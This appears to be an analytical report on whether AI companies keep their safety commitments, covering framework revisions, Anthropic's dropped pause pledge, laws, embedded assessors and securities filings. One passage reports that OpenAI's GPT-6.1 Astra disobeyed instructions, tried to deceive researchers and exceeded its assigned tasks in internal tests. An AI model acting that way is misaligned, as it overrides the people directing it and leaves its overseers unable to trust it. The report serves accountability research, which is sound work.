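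In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. They looked for evidence in material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

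The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple had the lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but with 11 companies at zero and none with full marks on its three indicators, it could not exceed 21%.)

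A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information, and companies have good reason to keep some security details private. The 17% is therefore better evidence of how little companies disclosed than of how badly they protected their models.

Some scores may be too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and earned most of the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organizations, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what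 their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway.

Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks. OpenAI had the highest total but did not earn this point, so a company can do well on a broad checklist without showing outsiders that its safety staff have any power.

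The scores also cover a single date. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but the first seven may have been following more of these practices before they signed. Researchers would need scores from before the signing to tell whether the commitments changed anything, and later scores to tell whether the work lasted.

### What companies promise in safety frameworks

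Since 2023, AI companies have published longer policies of their own, called safety frameworks, which describe how they test for severe risks and what they do when they find them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Twelve companies had published a framework by late 2025. Many of the promises are if-then statements. For example, if a model could help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will block dangerous requests and guard the model's weights more closely.

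These promises are more specific than those made to the White House, but many are still hard to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so the newness of the subject does not fully explain the low scores.

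The grades measure what companies promised rather than what they did, but they still matter for judging conduct because a vague promise is almost impossible to break. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development, and a company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps its word whether or not it pauses.

Evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks comes mostly from the companies. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted a few lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing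 the three-day delay, which outsiders would have struggled to discover, but it responded to the missed deadline by extending the testing interval to six months, saying that this would avoid rushed work.

### How often do the promises change?

A company can keep a framework on its website for years while changing the promises in it. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks and whatever each company had published about its changes. Seven companies had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

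Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what happens after a given test result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. The next step was to ask what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post:

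- **Announced:** The reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog stated that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partly announced:** The reader would learn that something in the area had changed, but not how. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. Its changelog said only that it was "adjusting the update cadence".
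- **Silent:** The reader would learn nothing about the change. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but in the next version it kept only an optional form of outside testing. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this.

Zhu then calculated two rates:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

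Suppose a company makes 20 material changes. It announces 7 fully, 7 partly and 6 not at all. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 13 ÷ 20, or 65%. The lenient rate, which doesn't, is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%.

The real figures were almost the same. Companies published accounts of eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent by the strict count and 30% by the lenient count. xAI made the other four revisions, which contained another 88 material changes, and published no account of any of them. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%. Leaving out the least communicative company makes the overall result look better, as it does with emissions targets that disappeared.

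| Revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
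| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

When companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. Many commitments did not change, so the 230 that companies weakened, removed or moved were 43% of the 536 in the earlier versions. Companies also added 173 commitments. If additions count as changes, the 75% share falls to 48%.

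The 43% is a rough base rate for how often one revision weakens a written commitment. If the risk were the same each time, about a third of commitments would get through two revisions without becoming weaker (0.57 × 0.57). But the rate varied widely between revisions. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 81% of its commitments in version 3.0, while Google DeepMind did the same to 15% of its commitments in version 3.1.

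Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies seem to have mentioned the affected area about equally often in both cases, but were less likely to say that a promise had become weaker than that one had become stronger. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one risk threshold partly by AI progress reaching about twice its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced that criterion with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates" and described its definitions as "sharpened".

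Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but omitted 27 of the 86 material changes, even on the lenient measure. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The most complete accounts were redlines, which are copies of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic published redlines for four of its seven revisions between 2023 and May 2026, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

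### How reliable are the silent revision figures?

Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. A model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Other runs of the same model then repeated the work, and Zhu rechecked every row where any run differed. Zhu also designed the rules and knew the hypothesis. Another drawback is that Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote two of the eight revisions in the main result.

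The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less on whether a company had announced it fully or only in part. In a test with two other Claude models, agreement with Zhu's codes on this last question was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The rechecking lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but it cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate is therefore more robust, while the lenient rate depends heavily on how specific a company's account must be to count.

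The rates also depend on the unit counted. A company that describes a group of changes in one sentence may get credit for announcing only some of them. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

Nobody has measured silent revision in other industries, so a rate of 64% may be ordinary for corporate policies. Silent revisions may also be unintentional, since people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences. This would explain many omissions, though not why weakenings were harder to recognize than strengthenings. The study also compares only documents, and a company can weaken a promise but continue the work, or stop the work without changing the promise.

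### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known change, which happened in stages, was to Anthropic's promise to pause AI development and deployment. The company's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

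| Version | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not comply with the required safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If the required safeguards were not ready, "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", with temporary measures that the chief executive and another senior officer could approve |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Pause the training of a model that needed stronger security until the security was in place |
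| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay a highly capable model if necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while Anthropic had a significant lead over competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Remain free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate |

Zhu classed the October 2024 softening as silent because Anthropic's account of version 2.0 did not mention it. The company did explain at length why it dropped the unilateral pause in version 3.0. The sentence added in April 2026 adds little assurance, since any company is free to pause its own work.

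Anthropic gave several reasons for the February change. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND had described the highest standard of protection for model weights, against the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

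Anthropic's central argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

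Whether this argument succeeds depends on what other companies would do during a pause. A pause might achieve little if they continued at full speed, but falling behind could be worth it if the pause persuaded governments or competitors to act. Anthropic originally hoped that competitors would copy its policy, and says that several did adopt similar frameworks. But no company has tested whether others would join it in a pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

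Anthropic added new obligations in version 3.0. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and, in some cases, have outside experts review it. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, although it describes the goals as nonbinding. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported meeting two of them. One was to launch ambitious security research projects, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Regular reports make it easier to notice if work stops, but a company can miss a nonbinding goal without breaking a promise.

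### Did Anthropic break its promise?

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has not kept its safety commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Others asked why a competitor should accept a limit that Anthropic would not.

In the narrowest sense, a company breaks a promise to pause if the conditions for a pause arise and it carries on. Anthropic says it restructured its policy before reaching the higher safety levels, and that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful companies went ahead. When its models approached the threshold for the third level, it put the required safeguards in place as a precaution in May 2025. But that same month it narrowed the matching security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders.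 The company had called the policy a living document and warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

People who relied on the 2023 promise could still reasonably feel misled. A pause commitment is useful mainly when pausing would set the company back, so removing it shortly before that situation arrives has much the same effect as breaking it. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it removed the unilateral pause commitment. This sequence fits both the company's explanation that its thresholds were too ambiguous to work and the critics' explanation that it dropped the limit when it was about to matter.

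Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the independent research group AI Now Institute, objected to both the February change and the policy's original focus. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that Anthropic's policy had always concentrated too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. On this view, many people would have been unprotected even if Anthropic had fully kept its pause commitment.

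The criticism grew when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On November 18, 2026, the day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center cited the loss of the unilateral pause and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

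Anthropic announced and publicly defended its removal of the pause in February 2026, so "quietly" is the wrong word for that change. The word does fit the softening of October 2024 and the smaller changes in version 3.0 that the company never mentioned. The number and fame of the signatories add little to this evidence, because they included both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, who presumably signed for different reasons.

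Other companies have also dropped limits they had set for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026. Zhu's figures cover only policies on catastrophic risk, so they would not include a military ban in a company's terms of use.

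### Promises that depend on competitors

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. Zhu counts this as a weakening that OpenAI announced, because the company listed it in the changelog. Google DeepMind made a related change in version 3.0 of its framework, which lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy the model.

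An unconditional promise is stronger on paper than one with an exception, but it may have an unstated exception. Readers of Anthropic's 2023 policy could have expected the company to pause regardless of what its competitors did, yet it later removed the promise largely because of those competitors. If OpenAI would lower its safeguards in the same circumstances with or without a stated exception, stating it in advance leaves readers no worse off and lets them know which event to watch for.

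The exception makes OpenAI's behavior easier to predict only if outsiders can tell when it applies. They can see a competitor release a model, but judging whether the model has dangerous capabilities and safeguards comparable to OpenAI's often requires private information. OpenAI's behavior would be easier to predict if an outside body decided when the exception applied, or if the company had to announce an adjustment before making it and keep its safeguards above a fixed minimum.

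A stated exception may also make a retreat more likely. A company that drops an unconditional promise has to explain itself, as Anthropic did, and may lose staff or customers, whereas a company that uses an exception can say that it followed its policy. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that one of them will trigger the exception. Suppose that a company has four competitors, and each has an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards in the next year. The chance that at least one triggers the exception is then 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), even if the company made its promise sincerely.

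If several companies have such exceptions, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could gradually weaken standards across the industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a similar cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

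Anthropic's current policy also contains promises that depend on competitors, and some of them apply only once competitors behave well. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to following its recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's safeguards, by contrast, apply unless a competitor behaves badly. Anthropic's approach could help companies that want to slow down together, but it offers no protection until the others have joined.

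### What the law requires when a framework changes

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but the law now imposes some of the duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the legal definition of a violation is unclear. A $1 million fine would be about 0.03% of what Anthropic spent on staff in the first half of 2026.

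The European Union's AI Act creates obligations for developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must have a risk management framework that meets certain criteria, and must assess it at least every twelve months. They must send any updated version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed.

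| | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the new version | The public | The AI Office |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days |
| Explanation required | A justification | A changelog stating how and why the framework changed |
| List of every changed commitment | Not required | Not required |

A company could satisfy either rule with a general description of the kind Zhu counted as partly announced. For example, it could say that it had made its security requirements more flexible without listing the ones it had loosened. Zhu found no improvement after the California law took effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect.

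Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, which marks the edits between two versions, would do most of this automatically. Anthropic made five material changes to its policy between versions 3.0 and 3.1. The redline marked all five but did not make clear whether two of them made the policy stricter or looser. Readers of the company's written summaries would have missed or misunderstood those two changes.

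The laws also let companies keep their more ambitious promises in a separate document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. It describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had contained the pause commitment, as its voluntary safety policy. If regulators accept this division, Anthropic could weaken the voluntary policy without violating the legally required framework. The threat of fines may even encourage companies to limit the legal document to promises they can easily keep.

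Anthropic promised in the compliance framework to publish a changelog with its reasons for any changes, which is slightly more than California requires. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But Zhu found that the company had removed the first three from its hosting website, so outsiders can read what Anthropic says it changed but cannot compare the texts.

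## Which signals would better show whether safety work will survive?

Safety frameworks, job advertisements and staff counts give only indirect evidence of whether safety work continues. The best signals would be ones that require the company to give something up or that outsiders can check. The table compares six possible signals. Its last column uses the teams that OpenAI closed because their endings are the best documented.

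| Signal | What to observe | Where an outsider can see it | How hard it is to fake | Could it have warned of a past ending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute delivered | How much of the promised computing power the team has received so far | Only in leaks, unless an outside assessor reports it | Hard if an assessor checks the records, easy if the company decides what counts | Yes, Superalignment was short of compute for months |
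| Tenure of leaders | How long the head of a team stays, and who follows | Team pages, papers, LinkedIn, news reports | Fairly hard, but a leader can keep the title and stop doing the job | Sometimes |
| Authority to block a release | Who can stop a launch, and whether they ever have | Safety frameworks, reports of delayed models | A written rule costs little, but blocking a valuable product is expensive | Only weakly, since most companies had not documented such authority |
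| Outside access | What assessors can examine and publish | Assessors' reports | Hard if assessors choose what to examine | Untested, since the closest arrangements began in late 2026 |
| Legal liability | Duties that a regulator, court or investor can enforce | Laws, court records, securities filings | Hard, because a false statement can lead to penalties | Probably not, since the closures broke no known legal duty |
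| Safety share of published research | The proportion of papers and posts about safety | Company blogs and lists of papers | Easy | No, OpenAI's share seems to have been rising |

Compute is the most promising signal because a team can lose it while keeping its name, staff and web page. A company could publish the share of promised compute it has delivered so far without revealing how much it owns. Suppose it promises a team 20 units, spread evenly over four years. After six months, 2.5 units are due, so if the team has received one, the company has delivered 40% of what it owes. This works only if the company says in advance when the compute is due and on what type of hardware. OpenAI's pledge specified neither.

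Changes of leadership have a mixed record as a warning that a safety team will close. Ilya Sutskever reportedly stopped directing Superalignment about six months before it closed, which would have been a useful warning if outsiders had known. But the closures of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment became public along with their leaders' moves, so those moves gave no advance warning. Relying on this signal would also have produced false alarms, since OpenAI's Safety Systems group survived changes of leadership.

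### OpenAI's delayed and cancelled models

Two OpenAI decisions in 2026 show a safety process affecting its products. In August, the company slowed development of its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. In September, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

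OpenAI had already paid to develop the model and had planned to launch it in October, so dropping it was expensive, but it had other new products to sell. As Gangwar notes, it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for an improved model.

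Even a company with little interest in long-term safety might have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because businesses are unlikely to trust an AI agent that ignores instructions and uses apps without permission. Another incident after the attack on Hugging Face would also have been especially damaging. The August slowdown is harder to explain commercially, because some customers would pay for a model with strong cyber skills. But a model that helped criminals could have brought lawsuits or government restrictions.

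The two decisions suggest that people at OpenAI could stop or slow a product in autumn 2026, but they are weaker evidence about what the company will do under different leaders or when it is behind its competitors. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If the requirements last, outsiders should see more delays, including some that let a competitor get ahead. A delay would be especially informative if the model worked well for ordinary customers and the danger fell mainly on other people.

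Neither decision reveals much about research with no immediate product, such as the work OpenAI had promised from Superalignment.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic risked more by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company would not let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

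The Pentagon contract at stake was worth $200 million, only about 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports for the third quarter of 2026. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened the designation in advance, so Anthropic knew it could lose much more than the contract. It has since warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections.

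Anthropic maintained its refusal for months, including while it was preparing to sell shares. This makes the refusal better evidence of a durable priority than a one-time decision that a company can quietly reverse. Other motives may have contributed, since many of Anthropic's employees and customers may have approved, and giving in would have been embarrassing once the company was in court.

The refusal was a poor predictor of whether Anthropic would keep its other commitments. In the same month, the company dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. It had also gradually abandoned a general ban on military use, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic may care more about preventing two uses of its models than about limiting its own pace, or it may have thought that a pause would achieve less. Either way, the refusal is strong evidence about those two uses and much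 weaker evidence about the company's safety research, which needs staff and computing power every month.

### Outside assessors

Outsiders could learn more about a company's safety research from people with access to the company. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, these groups examined areas such as deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work for long periods without help. Such tests can find problems in a model, but the testers do not necessarily see who at the company has the budget or authority to fix those problems.

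In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organizations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
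| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | A scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | METR publishes its own conclusions, without a company veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require redactions of sensitive information | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

Some of the details about Anthropic come from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

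A company's right to redact an outside review can matter more than its lack of a veto over the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

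Readers can therefore see where evidence was redacted, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

Access still helped METR notice things the public could not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an August report in which Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not necessarily false, but an outsider could easily have read it as ruling out a doubling.

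METR can also preserve a record when a company changes its account. In May 2026, METR published the original and updated versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, with an appendix explaining the differences. It expected Anthropic to update the public report, and promised another review if the final changes materially affected its opinions. If assessors did the same for safety frameworks, outsiders could spot unannounced revisions much more easily.

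*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR cannot meaningfully check Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

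Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, but the main concern remains. Anthropic made the commitment unilaterally, so it can presumably end the access unless a contract prevents it. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it could replace METR without breaking that pledge. It can also revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers outside reviews of its risk reports. OpenAI likewise chose its assessors, and its agreement for a "first phase" does not guarantee that the work will continue.

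The end of assessors' access could also be a signal. If a company had to give six months' public notice and let the assessors publish a final report, ending their access would at least be visible and somewhat embarrassing. Without that requirement, the company could let the contract expire and say it was reviewing its options.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, though assessors have so far concentrated on models and risks. The evaluators could report what percentage of its promised compute a team had received and whether its members still did the same work. A percentage would not reveal Anthropic's total compute, which the company considers commercially sensitive. Anthropic's staff can also anonymously report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and assessors could publish how many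 reports the company receives and how many it has resolved.

Assessors would need to take such measurements the same way each time to make them comparable. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access in model evaluations.

### Securities filings

Another source of information is the registration statement that a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. A company has more reason to be accurate in such a filing than in a blog post, because investors can sue over material falsehoods.

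The filing is most useful for showing who can change the company's priorities. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Because the directors only have to balance these interests, they could probably justify cutting a particular safety program.

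The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support, and that the Trust looks more like an ordinary governance body than one focused on AI safety.

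Anthropic also warns that ordinary shareholders may struggle to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. This makes it harder for investors either to cut safety programs or to insist on more safety work. Whether the programs survive therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's founders, and an observer should check again if several of them leave.

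A shortage of money is less likely to end a program soon. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. But it has made compute commitments that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If revenue fell, Anthropic could not quickly reduce those payments, so it might have to cut more flexible spending, including research. Observers could watch for this by comparing the payments due each year with the company's revenue and cash.

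Safety spending would be a more direct measure, but US accounting rules do not require companies to report it separately from other research and development. An AI company could still publish the figure, using a fixed definition and having an auditor check it. Investors could then see whether safety spending fell when the company needed to save money.

The filing's warnings are much weaker evidence of commitment. Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills. Anthropic writes that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. These admissions are unusual, but warning investors about a risk also helps protect a company from lawsuits. A company that planned to cut its safety research would have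 the same reason to include the same warnings.

Anthropic also kept considerable freedom over its policies. According to Mowshowitz, the filing shows that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but will take the other steps in Amodei's plan for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. OpenAI's plans are harder to compare. It had filed a draft by June, but its offering is now likely in 2027, according to *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026).

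### The safety share of published research

An outsider can count research papers without the company's help. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications list. Finke used a Google language model to estimate from each item's title how likely it was to be about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

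The share rose at OpenAI and slightly at Google DeepMind, but fell clearly at Anthropic. Taken at face value, this contradicts Anthropic's reputation as the company most focused on safety. But the measurement has several flaws:

- **Missing posts:** Anthropic publishes some safety research only on a separate alignment blog, which the count left out. An incomplete list of the missing items has about 15 entries, a large number next to the 86 posts in the sample. If Anthropic moved more of its safety work there over time, its share would appear to fall even if the amount of work grew.
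- **Different kinds of publication:** A paper on Google DeepMind's list is not equivalent to a post on the front page of OpenAI's website. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main AI models, which lowers its safety share.
- **Equal weights:** A short post counts as much as a project that occupied ten people for a year.
- **Secret research:** Companies rarely publish work that would help competitors build better models, so the published share may be very different from the share of staff time.

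Secrecy can even make a company look safer. If a company publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others, its safety share is 20%. Keeping 60 of the others secret would raise that share to 50% with no additional safety research. OpenAI's share was apparently rising in the last two years of its record while the company was closing its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, so it is risky to rely on the share alone.

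A better measure would track both the people and the problem named in an announcement. For example, researchers could count how many of Superalignment's original members still published on controlling systems smarter than people, and how many others at OpenAI joined them. This signal would lag, because papers can appear months after a team has stopped work. It would still help show whether an absorbed team's work continued or only its staff remained.

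### How much can several signals add?

An observer will usually have several weak signals instead of one strong one. Combining them can help a lot, but only if they provide different information. Suppose a safety program has an even chance of surviving, and an observer sees three good signals: its leader has stayed, it is publishing more papers, and it has hired new staff. Suppose also that each signal is twice as likely to appear if the program will survive as if it won't (a likelihood ratio of 2).

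If the signals are independent, the observer can multiply the ratios:

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The odds of survival are then 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But all three signals might have appeared because the company had a very profitable year. In that case, knowing about the second and third adds nothing to knowing about the first, and the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. The signals will also probably disappear together if profits fall.

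Most cases probably fall somewhere in between. If the second and third signals each have a ratio of 1.2 after accounting for the other signals, the odds are 2.88 to 1, a probability of 74%. To estimate such a ratio, researchers would take programs that had the first signal and compare how often the second appeared among those that survived and those that ended.

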